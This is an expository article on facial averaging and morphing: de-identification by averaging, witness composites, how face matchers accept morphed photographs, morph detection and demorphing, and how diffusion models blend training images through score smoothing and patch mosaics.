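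The survey *Face De-identification* (2024) lists attackers' outside knowledge as another limitation of the method. In the example, an attacker who knows that A and C were abroad when the camera recorded the scene can conclude that the image shows B. If the attacker also has the exact photographs of A and C, they can recover B's face by subtraction: 3 × 52 − 50 − 54 = 52. Newton and her co-authors acknowledge that clothes, behaviour or companions can reveal who a person is, and that someone could identify all k people and act against them as a group.

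Later versions changed what the program averages. A neutral face could come out smiling if its neighbours smiled, so in *Integrating Utility into Face De-Identification*, Gross, Airoldi and colleagues sorted the faces by sex or expression before averaging. Averaging pixels also left ghosted outlines, as in simple morphs. In *Model-Based Face De-Identification* (2006), Gross, Sweeney and colleagues avoided these by averaging the settings of a face model instead, and recognition still stayed below 1/k when each person contributed one image. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes a variant that averages very dissimilar faces, which in theory pushes recognition towards zero.

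### Several witnesses, one face

A police composite is a picture of a suspect that a witness builds from memory, with an artist or a computer program. Morphing the composites of several witnesses falls between the two kinds of averaging, because the images come from different people's memories but all attempt to show the same face. Vicki Bruce and colleagues reported in 2002 that such a morph can be a better likeness than a typical single composite.

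When the sources depict the same face, averaging them cancels some of their errors. Suppose four witnesses get the width of the jaw wrong by +6, −5, +1 and −8 pixels. The typical error is 5 pixels, but the average of their estimates is off by only 1.5. The third witness was closer, with an error of 1 pixel, but the police have no way of knowing which witness that is.

Averaging cancels only independent errors. If all four witnesses remember the suspect as younger than he is, or the software offers no nose like his, the error remains in the morph. If the four witnesses had seen different men, the morph would be a between-person average and would resemble each man less than a good single composite of him.

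### Who is in the mixture, and with what weight

The images in a mixture need not contribute equally. If the weights add up to 1, the formula for a single photograph extends to

mixture = **a** + W₁**d**₁ + W₂**d**₂ + … + (what remains of the **e** terms)

where W₁ is the total weight of all the images of person 1, W₂ that of person 2, and so on. The outcome therefore depends on each person's total share and not on the number of images as such. Take ten equally weighted photographs, six of one woman and one each of four other people. Her share is 60%, and each of the others has 10%. No rival comes close to her share, so she should be easier to recognise than in a 60/40 morph of two people.

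If all ten photographs show different people, each person contributes 10% of the blend. Their differences from the average face cancel best when the people are unrelated. Ten siblings share some features, which would remain after averaging and give the blended face a family likeness, though it may not match any of them.

### Do generated faces lie closer to the average?

A generator that blended its training faces heavily should produce faces closer to the average than real faces are. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller et al., 2023) uses face space to explain why people often take generated faces for real, and later researchers have measured where generated faces lie in that space.

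*Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness in Synthetic Faces* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) compared 400 photographs from FFHQ with 400 faces from StyleGAN2, a successor to StyleGAN, and 400 from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Software placed 478 landmarks on each face, and the researchers measured each face's distance from the average real face of the same sex and ethnic group. The mean distance was 0.053 for real faces, 0.046 for StyleGAN2 and 0.047 for Firefly. Both differences from real faces were statistically significant, but each was only about half the standard deviation among real faces, so the groups overlap heavily.

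The generated faces were 11% to 13% closer to the average. If a person's face moved that far towards the average, its identity strength would still be almost 90%, far too high for the person to become unrecognisable. The measure also counts a wide smile as a departure from the average, so part of the gap may reflect posed expressions rather than face shape.

In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues report that face recognition networks also place generated faces nearer the centre of face space. The more central a face was, the more likely people with exceptional face recognition ability were to judge it as generated, but ordinary participants showed no such pattern. Ivory and Nightingale likewise found no relationship between averageness and how accurately people told real faces from generated ones.

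Some evidence conflicts with this. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 people how much each of 40 faces would stand out in a crowd. Participants rated the real faces as less distinctive than the Firefly faces, which came from the same collection as those in the landmark study. A face with average geometry can evidently still look unusual, perhaps because of its skin or lighting.

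The size of the effect also depends on the generator. *FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for studying faces in rare diseases, includes a generator trained on photographs of patients. Across many facial measurements, the median variance of its faces was 94% of that of the real photographs, so their spread was only about 3% narrower. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found a much larger difference between two other generators. The average similarity score between different invented people was 0.15 for Qwen and 0.33 for FLUX.2 klein, and 40% of the FLUX faces were near-duplicates of others. Faces crowded together like this are harder to tell apart, whether or not they are close to the average of real faces.

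A memory experiment suggests that people have this difficulty too. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, showed 54 people real and generated faces, then pairs in which one face was new, and asked which face they had seen before. Overall, participants did better when the familiar face was generated (72.9% correct) than when it was real (66.6%). But when both faces were generated, they were right 65.5% of the time, compared with 74.8% when both were real.

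The generated faces' overall advantage came from pairs that mixed a generated face with a real one. In these, participants were right 79.8% of the time if they had seen the generated face and 58.2% if they had seen the real one. They probably leaned towards the generated face whether or not they had seen it. Pairs of the same type remove most of that bias, and in those pairs the generated faces were harder to recognise. The test used only 32 faces of each type, cropped and in greyscale, and all the generated ones came from one commercial supplier.

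## Why face recognition software matches a blend to several people

A face matcher compares only two images at a time, so it checks a blend against each person separately and can match it to several of them. At common thresholds, a blend of two people usually matches both, and simple geometry suggests that a blend of many more people could match them all.

### An equal blend of many people

The embeddings of unrelated people are usually close to perpendicular. Suppose, as an idealisation, that k people have embeddings **u**₁ to **u**ₖ, each of length 1 and exactly perpendicular to all the others. Their equal blend is the mean:

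**m** = (**u**₁ + **u**₂ + … + **u**ₖ) / k

Perpendicular embeddings have a product of zero, so only **u**₁ · **u**₁ survives in the product of **m** and **u**₁, which is 1/k. The squared length of **m** is a sum of k terms of 1/k² each, which makes 1/k, so the length is 1/√k. The similarity is therefore

cos(**m**, **u**₁) = (1/k) / (1/√k) = 1/√k

and it is the same for every other contributor.

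| People in the blend | Share of each | Similarity with each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.32 |
| 18 | 5.6% | 0.236 |
| 19 | 5.3% | 0.229 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.10 |

As more people are blended, the blend's similarity to each person falls much more slowly than that person's share of it, because the other people's face vectors point in different directions. In an equal blend of 18 people, the other 17 make up 94% of the mixture, but their contributions have a combined length of only √17/18 = 0.23.

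Borsukiewicz and colleagues set EdgeFace's threshold at 0.2316 for a false match rate of 0.1%. At that threshold, EdgeFace would match an ideal blend of up to 18 people to all of them, but a blend of 19 to none.

### Two people in unequal shares

If two people contribute shares w and 1 − w, the product of the blend with the first person is w, and the length of the blend is √(w² + (1 − w)²). The first person's similarity is

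w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

If two people's face embeddings are orthogonal and equally long, a blend of the embeddings that gives one person a share w has a cosine similarity of w/√(w² + (1 − w)²) to that person. The similarity is 0.71 at a share of 50%, 0.39 at 30% and 0.11 at 10%. It reaches the match threshold of 0.2316 when w/(1 − w) = 0.238, which is a share of about 19%. Any mixture between about 19/81 and 81/19 would therefore match both people.

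### Where real faces depart from the geometry

Real embeddings of different people are not exactly perpendicular. If every two people have a similarity of c instead of 0, the similarity between an equal blend and each contributor becomes

√((1 + (k − 1)c) / k)

If any two contributors have a similarity of c = 0.05, a blend of 18 people scores 0.32 with each of them, so the limit of 18 is too low. But the blend also moves closer to people who contributed nothing. An outsider with a similarity of 0.05 to each contributor would score 0.16. With 1,000 contributors, a contributor scores 0.226 and an outsider scores 0.222, because such a large blend is close to an average face and resembles everybody about equally.

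The calculation also assumes that the matcher compares the blend with the same photographs that went into it. A real test uses a new photograph of each person. If the new photograph has a similarity of 0.7 with the original, and the differences between the two are unrelated to the other contributors, every score is multiplied by 0.7. The limit then falls from 18 people to 9, and the share one person needs in a two-person blend to match rises from 19% to 26%.

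The largest uncertainty is whether blending two people's images also blends their embeddings. A matcher computes the embedding from the finished picture, so an equal mix of two faces may not have an embedding halfway between theirs. Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, separate a morph's geometry (where the features lie) from its texture (the colours and skin detail) and give each its own proportion. They report that matchers, like people, are more sensitive to texture. A morph with equal shares of two people's geometry but unequal shares of their texture could therefore match one person much better than expected and the other worse.

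Mixing the embeddings themselves and generating a face from the result tests the geometry more directly. In *Arc2Morph*, Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026) did this with Arc2Face, a diffusion model conditioned on a face embedding, and tested the faces on commercial matchers rather than the network that produced the embeddings. Averaging two people's embeddings directly gave an overall success score of 0.978 on one collection and 0.854 on another. Mixing them after converting each into the form that steers image generation gave up to 0.984 and 0.886. A face generated from the midpoint between two people in one network's face space is thus usually close enough to match both in other matchers' face spaces too, though the exact midpoint is not necessarily the best point to use.

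### How often matchers accept a morph as both people

Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2014), in *The Magic Passport*, first drew attention to the problem, showing that two people could both pass automated face verification with one morphed photograph. Since then researchers have measured it with the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that match all of their contributors. In the notation of Medvedev and Gonçalves (2025), in *MorphGuard*, it is

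MMPMR(τ) = (number of morphs whose lowest contributor score exceeds τ) / (number of morphs)

where τ is the match threshold. A morph that scores 0.41 with one contributor and 0.29 with the other counts as a success at a threshold of 0.2316. If the scores were 0.60 and 0.20, it would count as a failure, even though the average is higher.

A stricter measure, morphing attack potential, became part of an international standard in 2025. It counts the morphs that match both contributors across several photographs of each person and several face recognition systems, so one chance match has little effect on the result.

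Di Domenico and colleagues used it to compare their diffusion morphs with morphs from up to seven warping methods, which work like the morphing software in the psychology experiments. They set three commercial matchers to an FMR of 0.1% and used two test collections, FEI, which has photographs of 200 real people, and MONOT, which has images of 254 invented people.

| Morphs accepted as both people | FEI, by at least one matcher | FEI, by all three | MONOT, by at least one matcher | MONOT, by all three |
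|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping methods | 97.3–99.7% | 70.2–95.9% | 89.3–94.2% | 55.8–74.0% |
| Arc2Morph (diffusion) | 99.9% | 98.7% | 97.6% | 63.6% |

These rates fit the geometry well. An equal blend of two unrelated people should score about 0.7 before allowing for differences between photographs, far above a typical threshold at this FMR. The benchmarks also contain 30/70 morphs, whose weaker contributor has a much smaller margin. Di Domenico and colleagues think the lower rates on MONOT come from larger differences between images of the same invented person, which would reduce the scores as in the calculation above.

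On MONOT, however, three of the six warping methods had more morphs accepted by all three matchers than diffusion did. In a further test with ten varied images of each invented person, 84.3% of the Arc2Morph faces matched all ten images of both people on all three matchers. Arc2Face had also generated those images, which probably made them easier to match.

In *StableMorph*, Kabbani, Raja and colleagues (2025) compared all three families of methods on four matchers, also at an FMR of 0.1%. Their own method adapts Stable Diffusion to both people and guides it with a mixture of the two people's embeddings. The matchers accepted its blends roughly as often as those from two warping methods, two GAN methods and another diffusion method. Its acceptance was slightly lower on one photograph collection, but on a second it fell much less as more matchers had to agree. The researchers had chosen pairs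 of people with similar embeddings, which raises acceptance. If two people have a similarity of 0.2, their equal blend scores 0.77 with each, compared with 0.71 if their similarity is 0.

Kabbani and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the mixed embedding, the generated faces showed almost no influence from the two people and resembled some average face the model had learned. When they kept the embedding but left out the adaptation to each person, the faces were too different from both people. A generator can therefore blend two people into a convincing face that matches neither of them.

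Medvedev and Gonçalves report that one matcher matched 88.6% of simple warped morphs to both people in the blend, 85.5% of those from a diffusion model and 83.5% of those from StyleGAN. They used a lenient threshold, chosen so that the matcher would reject only 1% of genuine pairs. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the same matcher rejected 27.7% of genuine pairs in their test, so the threshold for the morph figures must have been considerably lower.

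Further training the matcher on ordinary photographs and morphs, with each morph labelled with both of its contributors, hardly changed the acceptance rates, which were 86.8%, 85.9% and 83.6%. Raising the threshold above 0.71 would block every ideal equal blend of two unrelated people, but would also reject any genuine photograph that scores below the new threshold.

An older smartphone accepted morphs much less often. In the third experiment of Robertson and colleagues, 20 volunteers each tried to unlock a Samsung Galaxy S3 ten times for each stored image. It opened on 91.8% of attempts when the stored image was the volunteer's own photograph, on 27% when it was a 50/50 morph with someone else, and never when it was the other person's photograph. The other person only fitted the same general description, so the pairs may have been less alike than those in the border control studies. Only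 the volunteers tried to unlock the phone, not the other people in the morphs, so the share matching both people could not have exceeded 27%. People who had not been warned about morphs accepted 68% of comparable ones, so the phone was stricter than they were, while current matchers at an FMR of 0.1% are often more permissive.

### Detecting a blend from one image

Software that looks for morphs can make two kinds of error. *FRVT MORPH* (2020), a test programme run by the US standards agency NIST, calls them the morph miss rate (the share of morphs that pass as genuine) and the false detection rate (the share of genuine photographs flagged as morphs). Researchers often summarise both as the equal error rate (EER), the value at the setting where the two rates are the same. Guessing gives an EER of 50%.

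When only the suspect image is available, most detectors look for traces of the mixing process, such as ghosted outlines, unusual texture or patterns in the fine detail. Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *Printed and Scanned*, tested eight such detectors on 204 genuine photographs and 5,483 morphs from six methods. The average equal error rate (EER) was 11.00% on the digital images. It rose to 41.85% after they printed and scanned every image, as happens in some passport offices.

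One detector's error rate rose from 5.10% to 77.51%, which is worse than guessing and means it mostly rated genuine photographs as more suspicious than the morphs. Scanning at a higher resolution made little difference, and a second scanner produced the same pattern. The printed morphs remained highly effective against four face matchers. Printing and scanning evidently hid the traces of blending but preserved the identities.

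Detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar types of morph. *Foundation and Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Presentation and Morph Attack* (2026) describes an evaluation by Colbois and colleagues in which detectors tuned to warping, GAN or diffusion morphs performed poorly on the other types. A detector that recognised two identities in one face should not have this problem. OrthoMAD, one of the eight detectors that Paulo and colleagues tested, attempts something like this by training a network to separate the two contributors into perpendicular parts.

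### Removing a known person from the blend

A border gate also has a live photograph of the traveller, which gives the software a trusted reference. Demorphing uses it to reverse the mixing. If the document photograph D contains a share 1 − α of the traveller L and a share α of an unknown person X, then in the idealised arithmetic

X = (D − (1 − α)L) / α

If the document is genuine, D equals L, and the formula returns L whatever value of α the program uses. If the document is a morph, the result is closer to the other contributor. The program can therefore compare the result with the traveller and raise an alarm when the two differ too much.

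A beard, glasses or bad lighting could also leave a difference and trigger false alarms. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni tested this in *Face demorphing in the presence of facial appearance variations* and found a serious problem only under extreme conditions that are unlikely at border gates.

Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026), in *Face Re-morphing*, take the opposite approach and mix the document photograph with the live one a second time. Their score is the change in similarity to the live photograph:

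Δs = cos(live, re-morph) − cos(live, document)

For a genuine document, all three images show the same person, so the similarity should barely change. For an ideal 50/50 morph, the document's embedding is at 45° to the traveller's, which gives a similarity of 0.71. Blending in the traveller's face again halves the angle to 22.5° and raises the similarity to 0.92, an increase of 0.22.

The same geometry gives a reason to doubt the method. If re-morphing always halved the angle exactly, Δs would depend only on the original similarity and would rank documents in the same order as a plain comparison with the live photograph. Any improvement over that comparison must come from real re-morphed images departing from the exact midpoint.

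On version 2 of the FEI morphs, the plain similarity had an equal error rate (EER) of 11%, averaged over four face recognition networks. Re-morphing reduced this to 7.2% with a diffusion method and 8.6% with warping. The EER rose to 17% with a StyleGAN method, and Jin and colleagues suggest that the identity drifted during generation. On AMSL, an easier collection of 50/50 morphs, re-morphing by warping made no errors.

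Jin and colleagues list published results alongside their own for version 1 of the FEI morphs. The equal error rate (EER) was 11.1% for the original demorphing method, 6.6% for re-morphing with the diffusion method, and 5.9% for the best earlier method. A border agency would probably want a stricter setting than the EER. At a setting that misses only 1% of morphs, demorphing wrongly flags 52% of genuine travellers, re-morphing with the diffusion method 54%, and the best earlier method 23%. They caution that the test protocols may not have been identical.

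Both methods do much better when the traveller is the weaker contributor. For re-morphing with the diffusion method on version 2, the EER was 1.1% in tests with the person who contributed 30% or 50% of the morph, and 11% with the person who contributed the other 70% or 50%. The two-weight formula accounts for this, since it gives a similarity of 0.92 at a 70% share, close to that of a second photograph of the same person, and 0.39 at a 30% share.

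### Recovering both people without a reference

In *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models*, Shukla and Ross (2026) try to recover both contributors' faces from the morph alone. They trained a diffusion model on 15,000 morphs of synthetic faces to generate the two original faces together, using additional cues about the morph from an AI model that processes both images and text. They count a recovered face as correct if a matcher accepts it as the right contributor at a false match rate of 0.1%.

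By this measure, the method recovered over 96% of the contributors to three of the four sets of warped morphs and about 95% of the contributors to diffusion morphs. For StyleGAN morphs, it recovered only 9.13% when measured with one matcher and 5.34% with another.

The high figures may overstate the method's success, because most morphs already match both contributors and a program that simply returned the morph twice would also score well. Shukla and Ross designed their model to avoid this, and their published examples show two different faces, but the measure does not rule it out. The low figures for StyleGAN may partly reflect morphs that had lost the contributors' identities before the method was applied.

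Shukla and Ross also point out that infinitely many pairs of faces could produce the same morph, just as 52 is the average of 50 and 54 but also of 40 and 64. The model outputs a pair that is plausible given what it learned about faces, but that pair may not be the right one.

### When the contributors number in the thousands

None of these methods transfers easily to an image generator. Most single-image detectors rely on traces that generated faces may lack. Even a perfect detector of generated faces would not show whose photographs influenced a particular face.

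Demorphing and re-morphing need a trusted photograph of one suspected contributor. Investigators could try everyone in the training set, but the signal is tiny if thousands of people contributed equally. In an ideal blend of 1,000 people, each contributor is 88.2° from the result, and an unrelated outsider is 90° from it. Re-morphing would give a Δs of 0.69 for the contributor and 0.71 for the outsider, a gap much smaller than the ordinary differences between two photographs.

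Recovering the contributors without a reference is even harder. Shukla and Ross's method assumes exactly two contributors, but a generator does not indicate how many people contributed to a face. Even a complete list of candidates would not be enough to identify them. An embedding has 512 numbers, while CASIA-WebFace contains more than 10,000 people, so many different sets of weights would produce the same embedding.

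The prospects are better if the contributions are very unequal. Suppose one person contributes a share w and n others divide the rest equally. The person's similarity with the ideal blend is

w / √(w² + (1 − w)²/n)

With 1,000 others and a share of only 1%, a contributor's similarity to the blend is 0.30, above the EdgeFace threshold. The minimum share needed to pass is about 0.75%, roughly seven and a half times that of each other contributor. A matcher could thus recognise someone who contributed less than 1% of a face. In practice the margin is narrower, because 1,000 embeddings cannot all be perpendicular in 512 dimensions. If everyone has a similarity of 0.05 with everyone else, the 1% contributor scores 0.26 and an outsider 0.22.

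Comparing a generated face with each training identity could therefore reveal a contributor with an outsized share, without undoing the blend. Most generated faces may have no such contributor. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found the ten real photographs closest to each generated image in several synthetic face datasets, and these most often showed six to eight different people. In most of the datasets, a single person dominated the closest matches for fewer than 5% of the images. However, a close match in embedding space does not prove that a person contributed, since a generated face can lie near people whose photographs had little influence on it.

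## How diffusion models blend their training images

At each step, a diffusion model moves a noisy image in a direction called the score. The score has an exact formula to which every training photograph contributes, much as each source face contributes to a morph. A model that followed this formula perfectly would only reproduce its training photographs. New faces therefore come from departures from the formula, and the kind of departure determines what the model blends together.

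### The exact score

Suppose that the training set contains n images, **y**₁ to **y**ₙ, each a long list of pixel values, and that σ is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the noise on each pixel. Generation starts with a large σ and ends at zero. For a noisy image **x**, the exact score is

s(**x**) = (**m** − **x**) / σ²

This is an arrow from the noisy image towards **m**, a weighted average of all the training images:

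**m** = w₁**y**₁ + w₂**y**₂ + … + wₙ**y**ₙ

The weight of image i depends on its distance from **x**:

wᵢ = exp(−|**x** − **y**ᵢ|² / 2σ²) / (the sum of the same expression over all n images)

Here |**x** − **y**ᵢ|² is the squared distance between the two images, which is the sum of their squared differences over all pixels. The exponential makes the weight fall quickly as the distance grows, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. If **x** was made by adding noise to a training image picked at random, wᵢ is also the probability that the image was **y**ᵢ.

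*Closed-Form Diffusion Models* (Scarvelis, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Solomon, 2023) traces the formula to 1961, long before image generators. The formula is the best possible solution to a diffusion model's training task, so a perfectly trained network would reproduce it.

### Why the exact score returns training photographs

The weights are nearly equal when the noise is strong and very unequal when it is weak. For example, two "images" might each be a single number, −1 and +1, with a noisy sample at 0.3.

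| Noise σ | Weight of +1 | Weight of −1 | Average **m** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 46% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 8% | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 99.99997% | 0.00003% | 1.00 |

Early in generation, the score points close to the average of all the training images. Later, it points almost entirely to the nearest one, even if another is only slightly farther away. This shift happens earlier with real images because small differences add up over many pixels. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. If the squared distance from **x** to photograph A is smaller than that to photograph B by only 0.001 per number, then at σ = 0.5 the weight of A is about 47 billion times that of B.

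Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe positive feedback when a model follows the exact score. Moving towards a training image raises its weight, which strengthens the pull towards it. When the noise reaches zero, the sample sits exactly on one training image. The exact score reverses the process of adding noise, so it can only lead back to the images that process started from. A model that followed it would therefore reproduce a training image every time, which is memorisation.

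Trained networks usually don't generate the images that the exact score would. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) started several generators from the same 1,000 noise images and compared the results on 64 × 64 versions of the FFHQ faces. They measured agreement with r², which is 1 for a perfect prediction of the pixels and 0 for a prediction no better than a flat average value. Two trained networks of different designs agreed with r² = 0.94, but the exact score agreed with the trained network at only 0.06.

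### Averaging neighbouring scores

Score smoothing is one kind of error in the score that produces new images. Scarvelis and colleagues applied it directly to the formula, without training a network to learn the score. For each noisy image, their program makes M slightly shifted copies, computes **m** for each, and averages the results.

Late in generation, **m** is practically the nearest training image. Suppose **x** lies near the border between photographs A and B, and seven of ten shifted copies of **x** are nearest to A and three to B. The smoothed score then points to 0.7A + 0.3B. If **x** is instead on A's side and far from any border, all ten copies are nearest to A, and the score points to A, as it would without smoothing.

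Scarvelis and colleagues prove that, as the steps get smaller, every sample ends at the plain average of M training images. The same image can appear more than once, as A does seven times in the example. Such an average is called a barycentre. Leaving out a random term that comes from the shifts, the weight of a group of M images is proportional to

exp(−M(|**x** − **c**|² + V) / 2σ²)

where **c** is the group's average and V is its variance, the mean squared distance of the members from **c**. The variance gives tight groups an advantage. Take M = 2 and σ = 0.5, and compare the pair 0.2 and 0.4 with the pair −0.7 and 1.3. Both average 0.3, but their variances are 0.01 and 1, so the tight pair gets about 52 times the weight. The tightest group of all is one photograph repeated M times, so smoothing makes copies less common without ruling them out.

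With 500 training points from a checkerboard pattern, a little smoothing brought the samples closer to the true pattern, but a lot also spread them over the blank squares. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) shows a similar progression, with samples first clustering around the training points and then filling in the surface the data lie on as the smoothing widens.

Scarvelis and colleagues also generated pictures this way. Averages of butterfly photographs, which line up well, looked plausible but softer than the output of a trained diffusion model. Photographs of faces line up less well, so averaging their pixels rarely gives a natural picture. For CelebA, the researchers therefore used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and expands it again, and made each face by averaging the codes of a few photographs. After they discarded samples identical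 to a training image, the remaining faces were varied and plausible, some with hats or glasses, though of lower quality than those of the best diffusion models. This is good evidence that blending neighbouring images can yield a new face, but the researchers did not check whether the new faces still resembled any of the people in the averaged photographs.

### A sample between two training points

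Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, worked out where samples end up when the training set contains only −1 and +1. Near the end of generation, the exact score pushes samples right of zero to +1 and samples left of zero to −1. Chen's smoothed version replaces the sudden switch at zero with a gentle slope.

The number δ says how far the score stays exact on the inner side of each training point. With δ = 0.4, the score is exact beyond −0.6 and +0.6 and smoothed in between. A smaller δ therefore means more smoothing, and δ = 1 gives the nearly exact score with no smoothed stretch at all. Within the smoothed stretch, the score is

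δ / (1 − δ) × x / σ²

For a sample at 0.3, the smoothed score is 0.4/0.6 × 0.3/σ² = 0.2/σ². The nearly exact score there is (1 − 0.3)/σ² = 0.7/σ², so smoothing reduces the push towards +1 by more than two thirds.

As the noise falls, δ shrinks in proportion to σ, and the smoothed stretch widens until it covers the whole gap. The sample keeps its relative place within that stretch. At 0.3 it is halfway from the centre to the edge at 0.6. When δ has fallen to 0.2, the edge is at 0.8 and the sample at 0.4. When the noise is gone, the edge is at 1 and the sample ends at

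x / (1 − δ) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

The result is a 75/25 mixture of the two training points, since 0.5 = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1). With the nearly exact score, the same sample would have ended at +1.

| Position when δ = 0.4 | End, nearly exact score | End, smoothed score | Mixture of +1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | +1 | 0.25 | 62.5/37.5 |
| 0.3 | +1 | 0.5 | 75/25 |
| 0.45 | +1 | 0.75 | 87.5/12.5 |
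| 0.6 or more | +1 | +1 | 100/0 |

For the last row, if the noise at this moment also has a standard deviation of 0.4, about 84% of samples lie outside the smoothed stretch and end on a training point, and the other 16% become mixtures. The same model can therefore produce both copies and blends, depending on the noise it starts from.

Chen extended the example to points in many dimensions. Smoothing changes the movement along the line that joins the two training points but leaves the pull towards the line exact, so a sample ends up exactly on the line. Stopping the exact process early instead leaves a training image with some noise still on it.

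### Why trained networks smooth the score

Nobody tells a diffusion model to smooth its score. Chen's explanation for why it happens anyway rests on two features of training.

When the noise is weak, the noisy training examples cluster around −1 and +1, and almost none fall in the middle of the gap. An error there adds very little to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Fitting the sudden switch at zero requires a function that bends sharply. Weight decay, a common training technique, penalises large weights in the network. For a two-layer network with a single input, this amounts to penalising the total bending of the function the network computes. A gentle slope across the gap greatly reduces the bending with very little loss of accuracy.

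Chen proves that the smoothed score bends nearly as little as any function can while keeping its error under a small limit. With a limit of 0.01, it bends at most 1.8 times as much as the minimum. Small networks trained on the two points learned scores that closely matched the smoothed score, and stronger weight decay produced a smaller δ.

In another experiment, Chen spaced the training points evenly around a circle and trained networks without weight decay. The samples again fell along nearly straight lines between neighbouring points, tracing a polygon instead of a circle. Training by small repeated adjustments seems to favour smooth functions even without an explicit penalty. Networks also filled in the gaps between points on curved surfaces in up to 20 dimensions. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly proposes that networks implicitly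 even out the weights given to training images at low noise, so that no single image dominates.

The polygon suggests why generated faces might lie slightly closer to the average than real ones. The middle of a straight line between two points on a circle is closer to the centre than either point. With eight points, the middle of each side is about 8% closer. Ivory and Nightingale measured a gap of 11% to 13% for generated faces, but a circle is a very crude picture of face space, and nobody has connected the two results experimentally.

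Chen's proofs cover tiny networks and evenly spaced points, and Chen notes that larger, more complex networks may depart from the exact score in other ways.

### Mosaics of patches

Score smoothing mixes whole images, but networks can also combine parts of different images because of how they process pictures. Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which compute each output pixel from a limited window of pixels around it and apply the same rule everywhere in the image. The exact weights for the training images depend on the whole noisy image, so a network that uses only a window cannot calculate them.

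Kamb and Ganguli derived the best score that such a network can achieve. The formula has the same form as the one for the exact score, but each pixel has its own weights, calculated only from the window around it. The positive feedback that locks the exact score onto one photograph therefore works separately in each part of the picture. One region can converge to a patch from photograph 12 while another converges to a patch from photograph 5,000. In the finished image, each pixel has the colour at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

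The simplest case has two training images, one all black and one all white. A model using the exact score can only generate those two. A model using the local score with windows of 3 × 3 pixels can generate any black-and-white pattern in which every pixel matches the majority colour of the window centred on it, and there are a huge number of these patterns.

The windows shrink during generation. Large early windows settle the overall layout, and late ones, less than about five pixels wide in these experiments, fill in the detail without information about the rest of the image. Kamb and Ganguli use this to explain why some generated trousers have three legs, because each part of the image develops a leg without reference to how many there already are.

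In a test of the theory, the formula and a trained network started from the same noise. On CelebA images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, the median r² between their outputs was 0.96 for a ResNet whose window was at most 17 × 17 pixels. For a UNet, whose window could cover the whole picture, the best version of the theory reached 0.90. That version allowed each patch to come only from the same position in a training image. CelebA photographs are aligned, with eyes and mouths in similar places, and the UNet apparently learned to use position. The UNet also produced better-structured faces than the ResNet.

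Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which break the theory's assumption by letting distant parts of an image influence each other. On small pictures of animals and vehicles, the patch formula still predicted such a network's output with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact score. In many cases, the network seemed to have turned the mosaic into a single coherent object with a smoother background.

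Several later studies have tried to improve on this. Niedoba and colleagues showed that the main patch models are versions of one formula with three settings: which pixels are compared between the noisy image and a training image, which output pixels each comparison supplies, and which training images are used. They then let a program adjust the first two settings gradually instead of using windows with hard edges. On FFHQ faces the best r² was 0.75, well below the 0.94 between two networks. The generated faces had roughly the right structure but contained artefacts and were not coherent as a whole.

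A Wiener filter, a much simpler method, did almost as well by this measure, with an r² of 0.73 on the same faces. It uses only the average training image and the way pairs of pixels vary together. Its mean squared error was larger, at 0.061 compared with 0.045 for the strongest patch model. Still, much of what the patch models predict does not seem to require patches from particular photographs.

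*Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why windows cannot fully explain how diffusion models generate images. Between the early and late parts of generation there is a short interval in which any purely local rule must fail, and the network needs information from the entire image. Network design also affects the results. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026), several designs trained on the same 1,000 CelebA images each generated a different range of faces. Niedoba and colleagues, however, describe networks of different designs as producing nearly the same images. The small size of the CelebA training set may explain why these findings differ. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the patch explanation to models that work with discrete symbols instead of continuous pixel values, but leaves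 networks with attention to future work.

### Blends where no real data lie

A blend of two training images may show something that could never occur in reality. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) use the term mode interpolation for samples that fall between two clusters of real data (the modes), where real data have practically no chance of appearing.

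Researchers first trained a diffusion model on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3, and then drew 100 million samples. A small share fell between the clusters. Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 made samples in the wider gap much rarer, and more training data also reduced them. With 25 clusters on a square grid, the samples outside the clusters fell only between nearest neighbours. When the researchers replaced the learned score with the true one, the samples between clusters disappeared. The learned score was a smoothed version of the true score, as in Chen's experiments.

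In their next test, Aithal and colleagues used pictures that could contain a triangle, a square and a pentagon, each at most once. About 5% of the generated pictures contained the same shape twice. The researchers mapped the network's internal representations and found that the pictures with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom, although they were not pixel averages. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some hands with six to eight fingers, which the researchers interpret as the same effect.

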